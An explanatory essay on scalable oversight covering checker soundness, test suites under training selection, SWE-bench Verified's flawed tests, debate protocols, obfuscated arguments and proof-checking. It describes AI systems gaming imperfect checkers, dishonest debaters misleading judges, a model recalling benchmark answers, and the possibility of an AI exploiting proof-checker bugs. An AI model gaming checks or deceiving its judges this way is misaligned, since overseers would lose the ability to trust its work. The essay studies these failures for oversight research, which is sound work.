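# True versus checkable in AI oversight: debate, recursive reward modelling, eliciting latent knowledge and proof-carrying code

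## The difference between a claim being true and being checkable

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot reliably judge unaided. Ordinarily, a supervisor can tell whether work is good by inspecting it, as when a senior engineer reads a junior's code. That stops working once the output is too long to read or requires expertise the reader lacks. Researchers look for procedures that let a weaker judge reach a justified verdict on a stronger system's output.

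Mathematics supplied some plain examples in the autumn of 2026. On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results that its models had produced. A day later, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked for years towards one of the theorems, found that its proof read "like something written by someone who's on psychedelics". On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) says mathematicians will probably need years to reconstruct the ideas for themselves. But *Verification files for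 the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that an independently written checker got through the whole proof in under 28 minutes, so within a day people had good grounds to trust a proof that nobody had read.

Most of the work people want from AI has no such checker, and several proposals try to supply a substitute or make such checkers usable for more tasks. Debate has two AI systems argue against each other in front of a human judge. Recursive reward modelling trains AI assistants to help people evaluate the next, more capable system. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of getting a model to report what it believes rather than what would satisfy its evaluator. Proof-carrying code comes with a formal proof that it obeys a safety rule, which the recipient's computer checks before running the program. The designers want true answers, honest models or safe programs,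 but the procedures only show that a checker accepted the result. How strong that evidence is depends on the checker.

### What a test suite can tell an overseer

Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts customer records. The property the company wants is that the program gives the right output on every input. The overseer, who decides whether to install the program, cannot try every input, and Rice's theorem (1953) rules out any general algorithm for deciding such facts about what programs do. So she relies on a checker, here a test suite, which runs the program on sample inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. The suite accepts the program if it passes every test and rejects it otherwise.

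A checker is sound if it accepts only when the property holds, even when someone is trying to get a false claim accepted. It is complete if an honest party can get it to accept whenever the property holds. Either is trivial to achieve alone. A test suite with no tests is complete because it rejects no correct program, and a test suite that rejects every program is sound.

Real suites fall between these extremes. Suppose the company runs its suite on 1,000 programs, of which 600 are correct. The tests accept 570 of the correct programs (95%) and 40 of the incorrect ones (10%). Since 93% of the accepted programs are correct, the overseer might reasonably install whatever passes. Now suppose the developer trains the AI system by rewarding it each time a program passes. The system learns to stop writing incorrect programs that fail the tests, because they get no reward, but incorrect programs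 that pass get the same reward as correct ones. If training continues until the tests accept every incorrect program the system writes, the suite passes 570 correct programs and 400 incorrect ones, and only 59% of the accepted programs are correct.

The tests are the same as before, but the 10% error rate depended on both the tests and the mistakes the system used to make, and training changed those mistakes. Real training would also turn some wrong programs into correct ones, so the fall need not be this steep. Good average accuracy therefore does not guarantee soundness under selection. Complexity theorists build this distinction into their definition of soundness, in which a prover makes a claim and a verifier checks it. A sound verifier may have a small chance of error, which comes from its own coin tosses, but the bound on that chance must hold for every false claim and every strategy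 the prover might adopt.

*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) measured the effect of selection in a deliberately small setting. The task was to recover a hidden program of four steps, each drawn from six arithmetic operations. A checker scored N candidate programs, and the researchers ran the top scorer on eight inputs to measure the share of correct outputs. When the checker executed the programs itself, that share rose from 0.079 with one candidate to 0.831 with 2,048. The researchers then replaced this checker with a statistical model that judged programs by surface features, such as how often each operation appeared. The top scores kept rising as candidates were added, but the share of correct outputs peaked at around 512 candidates and had dropped to 0.104 by 2,048.

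Their mathematics shows what is odd about that drop. If a checker's scores and true quality follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ, then the expected quality of the top scorer among N candidates, in standard deviations above the average, is approximately

ρ √(2 ln N)

when N is large. For any positive ρ this keeps growing. An imperfect checker in this model slows progress without ever reversing it, so the measured fall has to come from something that a single correlation misses: the very highest scores were going to bad programs. In a larger version of the experiment, with around ten billion possible programs, quality levelled off instead of collapsing, at about a third of what the executing checker achieved. These are toy domains and the surface-feature checker was meant to be shallow, so the numbers will not carry over to real systems. But the researchers also tried language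 models as judges. There, prompting a model to fool the judge failed, while simply picking the judge's favourites from honestly produced answers opened a large gap between judged and actual quality. The false claims that get through need not come from anyone trying to deceive.

Checkers can also reject correct work. Developers score AI systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults from 12 open-source projects. The system is given the code and a description of the fault, but not the tests, and its fix counts only if it passes every test. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, with three experts reviewing each problem, and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each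 problem, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of them, mostly tests that reject correct solutions. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required specific implementation details. For example, one test suite imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that doesn't appear in the description, so a correct fix that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description didn't ask for. One task describes a single fault in a mathematics library, but its tests check that three have been fixed.

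OpenAI chose those 138 problems because a model kept failing them, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. Still, roughly 82 of them were faulty, so the rate for all 500 problems is at least 16%. That is higher than the 5 to 10% that the research institute Epoch AI had estimated earlier in *SWE-bench Verified*.

The failure of completeness also distorted what the scores measured. When tests reject correct solutions, the systems that do well are disproportionately those that have seen the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's auditors had judged almost impossible. On a task whose tests required an unmentioned parameter, its written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

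### P, NP and PSPACE

Complexity theory has exact terms for the difference between finding an answer and checking one. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution that quickly, whether or not it can find one that quickly. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. No known method is significantly faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a proposed group by looking up 44,850 pairs. Whether P equals NP remains open. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*, report that most computer scientists believe the two differ, which would mean that some problems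 are far harder to solve than to check. PSPACE is a wider class, containing the problems that a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. One typical problem is whether the first player can force a win in a game of many moves. A winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do, so if the opponent has ten options at each of twenty turns, it must cover 10²⁰ lines of play. A computer can explore them one at a time and reuse its memory, but as far as anyone knows, no short written solution would let a checker avoid exploring them.

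Some claims are easier to check when they are true than when they are false. The 300 names prove that the group of friends exists. If no such group exists, that is also a fact about Facebook, but nobody knows a general way to prove it that is short enough to check.

### Four questions to put to a checker

An argument that some procedure lets people oversee a stronger AI system has to answer four questions:

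1. Does evidence exist that the checker could follow?
2. Can a party with limited computing power find that evidence, or find the flaw in a false claim?
3. Does the checker stay sound when training or selection favours whatever it accepts?
4. Is the checked statement the property that the overseer meant?

Whether usable evidence exists depends on who is checking. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, proves that a judge unable to tell two inputs apart must give both the same verdict. If one contains a true claim and the other a false one, the judge gets one wrong, and the verdict gives no sign of the error. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, had a jury of three OpenAI models grade security analyses written by other models, and gave it the code, the reasoning and a reference answer. The jury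 marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. One analysis blamed a memory overflow on null characters embedded in a string. The jury had everything needed to refute this claim but could not use it, and unanimously accepted the analysis. Two human reviews rejected it because the functions involved all stop at the same null character, so the overflow cannot happen that way.

Evidence can also be easy to check but too hard to find. Suppose a program takes a 64-bit number and gives the right answer for every number but one. A single run on that number would prove the program faulty, but trying every number at a billion a second would take nearly 600 years. If the code is so tangled that reading it gives no clue, in practice nobody will find the fault. Any scheme that relies on one AI system to expose another's mistakes therefore needs a reason to expect that those mistakes can be found.

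The question about selection applies even to proof checkers. Aaronson observed in November 2026 that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed retracting, while several without certificates had. That record is excellent, but like the 93% in the test-suite example, it covers only what has happened so far. In the same post he noted that bugs in Lean's kernel, the core program that checks each step, had previously allowed proofs of 0 = 1. He thought a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such weaknesses to prove something false, though he saw no sign that this was happening. The Riemann proof had an extra safeguard, because a bug in one checker would not have been enough to let a false proof through. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how several checkers, written by different people in different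 programming languages, all accepted the proof.

Even a flawless checker can approve the wrong statement. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) treats this as the main worry about machine-checked mathematics, ahead of bugs in Lean. Somebody has to translate the theorem into Lean, and if they make a mistake, the computer verifies a different theorem. The mismatch between the checked statement and the intended property is called the specification gap. The Lean and Mathlib communities could close this gap for the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already vetted a formal statement in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. No library holds a vetted formal statement of "this model is honest" or "this system is safe".

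### Stated assumptions and unnoticed steps

Every case for an oversight method includes a step from "the property holds" to "the overseer can certify it", meaning that she can reach a justified verdict with the time, information and skill she has. Some authors prove this step, some state it as an assumption, and some take it without noticing. A developer might write, "Programs that pass our tests are nearly always correct, assuming that training has not pushed the errors into places we do not test." A reader can test that assumption, for example by writing new tests that played no part in training. Another developer might write, "The program passed our tests, so it is correct." This conclusion may be true, but it relies on the same assumption without stating it, which gives readers no reason to examine it.

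Li and colleagues propose a reporting rule that would expose such steps. Researchers would label every link between their evidence and their conclusion as supported, unsupported or assumed, and a conclusion that relies on an assumed link would be conditional at best. Conditional conclusions can still be useful. For example, widely used encryption relies on unproved assumptions that certain mathematical problems are hard, and because cryptographers write those assumptions down, others know what to attack.

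## Debate as proposed in 2018

Debate is a training method for questions where a person cannot judge an answer by inspecting it, but might be able to judge an argument about it. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, described it as a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob:

1. Both debaters receive a question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
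4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is zero-sum), so each tries to maximise its own chance of winning.

The judge's instructions might be to pick the debater who said the most useful true thing. Neither debater is told to lie, and both may defend the same answer. They train by playing each other, much as AlphaZero learned Go by playing itself. Once training is over, the developer can stop the game after step 2 and use the answer. Nobody then judges a debate about that answer, so the overseer is trusting that training made honest answers the winning ones.

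Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where to go on holiday, and Alice answers Alaska while Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing left that could change the judge's mind, she concedes. They never discuss the beaches or flight prices, and strong players wouldn't need to, because Alice would have raised flight prices if they were a better argument for Alaska. The judge can therefore decide after a short exchange, without exploring the enormous tree of possible arguments. Similarly, an amateur can get a good idea of which of two professional Go players is stronger by watching one game and counting the score.

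The proposal depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they hope that telling the truth will be the best strategy for both debaters and that ordinary training will find it. One later test on language models gave mixed results. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models were more persuasive when they defended what they believed, but that their arguments against their own beliefs were rated higher for quality.

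### Why perfect debaters could settle any PSPACE question

The paper's theory replaces the human judge with a computer procedure, H, which reads a statement and outputs whether it is true. H must be fast, meaning it runs in polynomial time, while the debaters have unlimited computing power.

If H answers a question q on its own, it can handle only problems in P. If Alice may supply evidence x, such as the 300 names in the Facebook example, H can also handle questions of the form

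∃x H(q, x)

which means "there is an x that H accepts". These are the problems in NP. Now let Bob reply with a statement y:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

The formula is true if Alice can make some statement x such that H accepts no matter what Bob replies, so Alice has a winning move. If it is false, every x has some reply y that makes H reject, so Bob can always win. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for all" to the formula. When the number of turns can grow as a fixed power of the question's length, such formulas can express every problem in PSPACE. This gives the theorem that, for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many steps gives the right answer.

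Irving and colleagues take the fact about PSPACE from a textbook. To see why it holds, suppose that a computation has m bits of memory and Alice claims that it ends in "yes". Its memory can be in at most 2ᵐ different states, so if it finishes, it finishes within 2ᵐ steps. Alice states what the memory contains at the halfway point. Bob picks the half that he thinks she has got wrong, Alice gives the midpoint of that half, and they continue. After m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can run herself. If Alice's original claim is true, she can give correct midpoints and Bob will never find an error. If it is false, at least one half is false at every stage, so Bob can keep picking a false half until he reaches a false step. A computation with 300 bits of memory could run for 2³⁰⁰ steps, far more than any computer could carry out, but the debate about it would take 300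 rounds.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, trace the mathematics of all-powerful parties persuading a fast judge back to 1981 work by Chandra and others on "alternating" computers. Irving and colleagues' contribution was to suggest that a person might take the place of the judge, H.

### Counting primes

The paper's worked example is counting prime numbers. A computer can quickly test whether a single number is prime, but counting the primes below a very large number takes far longer. In the debate, Alice states the total and then a count for each half of the range. Bob picks the half whose count he says is wrong, and they repeat this until one number is left.

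There are six primes up to 16: 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose that Alice claims seven.

| Range in dispute | Alice's claims for the halves | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16, claimed 7 | 1–8: 4 and 9–16: 3 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 9–16, claimed 3 | 9–12: 1 and 13–16: 2 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 13–16, claimed 2 | 13–14: 1 and 15–16: 1 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 15–16, claimed 1 | 15: 1 and 16: 0 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

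The judge checks that each pair of claims adds up to the number in dispute, and then checks whether 15 is prime. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses, and the judge did not have to count the primes up to 16.

Bob did have to know the counts. If he had picked 1–8 in the first round, where Alice's figure was right, she could have told the truth from then on and won, even though her total was false. If Bob had guessed at random, he would have had a one in sixteen chance of picking the false half all four times.

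The judge has little work to do even when the numbers are large. For the primes up to 2²⁰⁰, a number with 61 digits, she checks 200 additions and tests one number. But the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting primes up to 2ⁿ takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, which here is about 10³⁰. A machine that did a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years. If Alice's total is off by one and Bob cannot do the count, he has to guess which half of the range contains the error, and he must guess correctly more than a hundred times in a row before the range is short enough to count directly. An honest Alice could not work out the right total either.

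### Where the argument passes from true to certifiable

If Alice's total is false, at least one of her halves must be false, whether or not anybody knows which. The judge can rely on reaching the right verdict only if Bob can find a false half every time. The theorem ensures that he can by assuming that the debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Without unlimited power, Bob can fail, because a dishonest debater may be able to produce an obfuscated argument, which contains an error that neither side can locate.

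Later theory greatly reduced how much the judge has to read, but it did not make Bob's task easier. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, consider a question that a circuit of s logic gates can answer. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to one whose output does not follow from its inputs. The judge checks only that gate, so she reads about log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with a million gates, that is about 23 bits, but Bob still has to find the faulty gate. The judge also needs to read very little for PSPACE problems in general, but the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

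Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that the theorem doesn't establish that people could supervise AI systems on any PSPACE problem, because a winning strategy may exist without there being any way to find it. They also doubt that computing power is the right thing to model. Even a very advanced AI system is unlikely to solve the worst cases of problems this hard, and its advantage over people may come mostly from having learned more about the world.

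The assumption of optimal play depends on effective training as well as sufficient computing power. OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI safety via debate*, which has the same title as the paper, acknowledges that self-play had worked well for Go but came with no theoretical guarantee. Irving and colleagues describe a possible failure in which both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer encounter any. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while.

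The proof's other big assumption is that the judge, H, follows a rule chosen to suit the problem. In the prime debate, the judge knows that the halves must add up and how to test a number. A manager deciding whether to interview a job applicant, another of the paper's examples, has no such rule. Optimal debaters would give whichever answer her way of judging favours, and the theorem does not guarantee that this answer is true.

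Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and note at the end of the paper that the theory treats judges as "limited but free of error". They therefore present the step from true to certifiable as an assumption. Anyone who cites the theorem as proof that people can supervise superhuman AI omits that assumption.

### What a human judge would need

Debate needs some evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues show this with an example in which both debaters have seen how a coin landed and the judge never will. One debater can say heads and the other tails, and nothing either of them adds will help the judge decide. Much of what people want to know about AI systems could be like the coin if the only evidence is what the systems say about themselves.

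The judge also has to be willing to change her mind. People tend to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, so if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may not be able to persuade her otherwise. One remedy in the paper is a majority vote among several judges. This works if their errors are independent and each judge is right more often than not. If nine such judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right 73% of the time, but if a widespread misconception lowers each judge's accuracy to 40%, the majority's accuracy falls to 27%.

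*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) makes the same point about debate as a whole. Debate could help a judge who accepts correction overcome her biases, but a judge who is happy to have them confirmed would reward debaters for reinforcing them. Debate might therefore work only with judges above some threshold of ability, though the paper presents this as an intuition and leaves open whether people are above it. In an informal trial, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who judged the liar the winner. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert didn't realise this and so never corrected the misunderstanding. In a second debate, a judge could ask questions throughout.

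Occasional mistakes by the judge could do a lot of damage in training. Lechner and colleagues model debaters that have to learn the judge's standard from her verdicts. They construct problems where a good learner makes only d mistakes if every verdict is correct, but where k wrong verdicts can force any learner to make a number of mistakes proportional to d × k. Learning directly from labelled answers is less sensitive to such errors, because k wrong labels need not cause many more than k mistakes in the long run. A judge who is wrong in a small share of debates could therefore produce a debater that is wrong on a much larger share of questions. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show how often the problem would arise in practice.

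### The MNIST experiment

In 2018 language models were too weak to hold a useful debate, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small image-recognition network that saw only a few pixels of each image. The researchers trained it on random nonzero pixels. It named the right digit 59.4% of the time with six such pixels and 48.2% of the time with four.

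In the debates, both players saw the whole image. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge, who then chose between the two digits. The honest player won 88.9% of the time when the players revealed six pixels in total, and 85.2% when they revealed four.

Much of the gain came from requiring the liar to name a digit in advance. Without that rule, the liar won whenever the judge guessed any wrong digit, and the honest player won only 74.4% of games with six pixels and 59.7% with four. The rule therefore accounted for about half of the improvement over random pixels in the six-pixel game and over two-thirds in the four-pixel game.

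The lies that succeeded were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected that the cause was the rule that players could reveal only nonzero pixels. An honest player could have refuted an 8 by showing a black spot where an 8 would have a white stroke, but the rule did not allow it. This is a failure of completeness, because the honest side had no way to present evidence that the judge could have understood.

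The experiment left out most of what makes debate hard. The players could choose misleading pixels, but they could not lie about what a pixel showed, so the judge could accept every revealed pixel as accurate. The players were also search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so. This comes close to the optimal play that the theorem assumes, so the experiment does not show whether trained debaters would find such good moves. The players' only advantage over the judge was that they could see more of the picture, whereas an overseer of advanced AI also has to cope with debaters that reason better than she does.

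An informal game with human players did allow lying. Two people looked at a photograph of a cat or a dog and argued about it before a judge who couldn't see it. Each could reveal only one pixel. If Alice says that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye, Bob might claim that it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and they go on until they disagree about a single pixel, which she reveals. The honest player usually won, but people find it hard to invent consistent details quickly, so the result may not carry over to AI systems. In later experiments, language models argued before human and model judges. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were more accurate with debate than with a single adviser assigned the wrong answer half the time.

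Debate can fail even if nobody can lie about the evidence. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, generalise the MNIST game to a world made up of many features. Each debater truthfully reveals a fixed number of features, and the judge rewards whichever answer is closer to her final belief. The best strategy is therefore to predict that belief, whether or not it is true. For example, if the question is whether an odd number of four switches are on, and each debater may reveal three switches, an honest debater can reveal three of the four while the opponent reveals only irrelevant ones. The judge thinks the fourth switch is equally likely to be on or off, so her belief stays at 50%. Both debaters then do best by answering "50%", although the true answer is either yes or no. If only three switches were relevant, the honest debater could reveal them all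 and the debate would give the right answer. For some questions, the winning answer can be as wrong as possible.

### Concepts the judge lacks

A judge can sometimes rule on statements that she doesn't understand. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long, in a field of mathematics that the judge has never studied. Alice claims that the first mistake is a particular lemma on page 1729, and the argument narrows to a single inference. Alice and Bob agree that a "free functor" is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. The judge may not know what a functor is, but she can see that its uniqueness follows from the agreed statements and award the win to Bob. Alice can't switch to disputing another statement, because she has already committed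 herself to where the first mistake is.

This works because the steps are formal. But people also use concepts that nobody knows how to reduce to rules, and an AI system might use some that people do not have. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) restates the worry that a judge may be unable to tell the truth from a sophisticated lie once both are beyond her "reasoning horizon". For example, a judge in 1850 might have to decide whether two identical clocks would still agree after one of them had made a very fast journey. They would not, but to explain why, the honest debater would have to overturn the judge's whole idea of time, while the liar could just say that time passes at the same rate for everyone. It would be enough for the honest debater to show flaws in the judge's idea of time, without teaching her relativity, but no instrument then could have detected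 the difference between the clocks, so she would have had no way of checking.

Irving and colleagues propose letting debaters admit ignorance when a question is too hard. The judge would reward a debater who says that the question cannot be settled and successfully defends that position. For instance, Alice might argue that Alaska and Bali are too different to compare. To beat her, Bob would have to find an advantage of Bali that no advantage of Alaska offsets. In a debate about who wins a board game, with room for only 100 moves, Alice might say that the game will last longer and then play to delay defeat, while Bob tries to win quickly. If he wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question could be settled.

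In principle this protects soundness but sacrifices some completeness, because the judge gets fewer answers but can still trust the ones she gets. Judging this way is hard, however. The judge in 1850 would have to prefer "you are not in a position to settle this" to a clear answer that agrees with everything she knows. The 2018 paper concedes that developers would notice if debaters pleaded ignorance so often that debate became useless, but might not notice a question on which Alice should have pleaded ignorance and Bob could not convince the judge of it.

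## Errors nobody can locate, and the debate protocols designed to handle them

The players in the MNIST game could try thousands of continuations before each move. In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI studied how debate works when people have to think of the moves themselves. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates in which two people who understood a physics problem argued about it in front of a judge who did not. One debater honestly defended the right answer, while the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They were looking for rules that put dishonest answers at a fundamental disadvantage, so a slight advantage for honesty would not have been enough.

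They took the questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. In one, an ice cube containing a large air bubble floats in water, and the question is whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. The level stays the same, because a floating object displaces its own weight in water and the trapped air weighs almost nothing.

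### Rules that pin a debater down

At first the debaters exchanged free text, and even clever, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not reliably find the right answer. Dishonest debaters ignored awkward questions, pretended to misunderstand them, or steered away from the weak parts of their case. The team therefore made each debate narrow round by round, as the prime-counting debate does. In each round, both debaters make a few short claims and object to some of the other's. One disputed claim becomes the subject of the next round, and the judge decides the whole debate on the last and smallest dispute.

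Dishonest debaters could exploit ambiguous words. In a debate about an iceberg containing an air bubble, the dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg's displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. If her opponent denied that the displacement increases, she could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice. If he denied that the water spills, she could say that it meant the ice and the air together. Each claim was true under one of these meanings, but neither meaning made both claims true.

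The team's remedy was cross-examination. The honest debater questions copies of his opponent as she was when she made the claim, so they do not know which half of the argument he is now attacking. If the copies consistently answer that "the iceberg" means the ice alone, he attacks the half that this meaning makes false. If their answers vary, he shows the judge the contradiction. Developers can easily save a copy of an AI system, but the human debaters had to use substitutes, such as going back and replaying the debate when an answer surprised the other side.

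In theory, cross-examination also lets debate settle harder questions. A debater can commit to an argument far too long to write down, because the opponent can question separate copies of the debater about any part of it and compare their answers. Debaters with unlimited computing power could then settle any question in NEXP, a class that researchers believe is larger than PSPACE and in which a written solution may be exponentially long.

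In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported rules that also covered probabilities. Suppose a claim is 98% likely to be true, and the honest debater says so while the dishonest one says 99.99%. If the judge favours whoever came closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98 times in 100. The new rules scored how strongly the outcome favoured one probability over the other, so the dishonest debater gains a little 98 times and loses heavily twice. Debaters also had to give up a few points to choose where the debate went next, which stopped them from asking the same question for ever. They could also challenge an argument whose claims were all true but which led to the wrong conclusion.

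### An error that neither side can find

Even after all these changes, an honest debater could know that an argument was wrong and be unable to find the error. Beth Barnes had run into this problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She knew that without friction both jets must reach equally far, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But the dishonest side had an argument from Bernoulli's principle, which relates the pressure in a fluid to its speed, and she could not say which step was wrong. An honest debater in that position can only insist that there is a mistake somewhere, and a dishonest debater can say the same about a sound argument.

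As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, every physics question they were studying allowed a long, false argument that was plausible at each step and wrong in a few places that neither debater could identify. Even if both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, the honest one had no better reply than that each step had a small chance of being wrong.

They illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but the test does not reveal the factors, and finding them is so hard that a common form of encryption relies on it. Suppose the question is whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater cites the test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims:

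1. RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X.
2. RSA-2048 has no prime factor above X.

At least one claim must be false, but a debater who could reliably say which would be able to factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong, but that she doesn't know which. If both debaters keep breaking their arguments into smaller steps, the steps the judge checks will all be right in the honest argument and almost all be right in the dishonest one.

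Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater could point out that checking a proof about a test is much easier than factoring. If nobody finds a mistake in the proof, that is good evidence that it has none, whereas nobody would expect to find the factors even though they exist. The honest side in the physics debates could not point to such a difference.

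Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. If the judge checks ten steps at random, she has a 1% chance of finding the error. Otherwise she sees ten correct steps, just as she would if the argument were sound. The table shows how her chance of finding at least one error rises with the number of wrong steps and the number of checks.

| Wrong steps in 1,000 | Ten random checks | 100 random checks |
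|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 65% | over 99.9% |

Telling judges to distrust long arguments would not help, because honest arguments can be long too. Barnes and Christiano mapped two honest arguments about their physics questions, and after around 30 claims in each they had laid out less than half of the argument. Where the debaters finally disagreed, their probabilities differed by at most a few percentage points, such as nearly 100% against 96%. A judge would often have had to be at least 99% sure of her own view to side with the honest debater.

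This evidence is informal. A small group of researchers and contractors played the debates, the report gives no success rates, and, according to a reply in the discussion below it, nobody had systematically asked other experts to look for the flaws. The evidence does show that such arguments exist in ordinary language, outside cryptography. Debates between people cannot show how often training would lead AI systems to use them.

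### From NEXP down to MA

The theorems about PSPACE and NEXP assume that debaters have unlimited computing power, which nobody expected of real debaters. Barnes and Christiano had hoped that AI systems could represent a huge argument internally in a clever way and unpack just the parts the judge needed to see. After the experiments, they called this hope "overly optimistic". They concluded that if the debaters can do only polynomial-time computation, the judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA.

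MA stands for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who has unlimited computing power, gives Arthur a proof, which Arthur checks in polynomial time, tossing coins if he wants. If the claim is true, some proof convinces him with a probability above 2/3, and if it is false, no proof convinces him with a probability above 1/3. MA is therefore close to NP, with some randomness added to the checking. For debate, this means roughly that the whole argument must be short enough for the debaters to check with their own computing power. Debate could still help a judge who has much less time than the debaters, but it would no longer work for arguments that are too large for anyone to go through.

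The loss matters because experts know many things they cannot set out in this way. A physicist may be justified in being 90% confident of a conclusion because the same approach has worked in hundreds of similar cases. To convince a layperson, she would need an argument in which the layperson can verify every step. That argument may be enormous and have little in common with how she reached her view, and she might be unable to find a mistake in it herself.

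Barnes and Christiano identified two kinds of argument that a judge could still trust. One is small enough for the debaters to find even a single flaw. The other is robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws, in which case random checks would find one, as in the bottom row of the table. Most protocols that theorists have proposed since then rely on one or both kinds.

### Writing the whole argument out

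*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) limits how much the honest debater has to compute. It represents human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that a computation can query but not inspect. A task is a list of instructions, some of which query the oracle. In the paper's example, a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine improves learning in college students gives instructions to collect the studies, leave out any with clear methodological flaws, and analyse the rest. Deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires a query to the oracle. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they have learned about human judgement, while the judge can ask actual people.

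In the simplest version, each question to the oracle has one fixed answer:

1. Alice writes out every step of the computation, including the answers that she predicts people would give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking the oracle at most one question.

If Alice's result is false, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by doing the computation himself and comparing. For a computation of T steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and wins even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. For tasks of this kind, the theorem proves that refuting a lie is no harder than telling one, which the 2018 paper had left as an empirical question. The RSA trick fails because Alice would have to write out a search through every possible factor, which she could never finish.

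In practice people disagree, so the authors also consider an oracle that answers "yes" with some probability, as if the judge had picked a person at random. Alice might predict that 75% of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls people and checks whether the share is close enough to 75%. This creates a new danger, because errors too small for the judge to detect could add up over a long computation. The theorem therefore has a condition. If M is the computation, x its input, and O and O′ are two oracles, then for some number K

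|P[M with O outputs 1] − P[M with O′ outputs 1]| < K × (largest difference between O and O′ on any question)

for every input x. With K = 2, moving the oracle's probabilities by up to one percentage point moves the probability of the final result by less than two points. An average over a large population meets the condition easily. Whether an odd number of people in that population would say "yes" does not, because changing one person's answer reverses the result.

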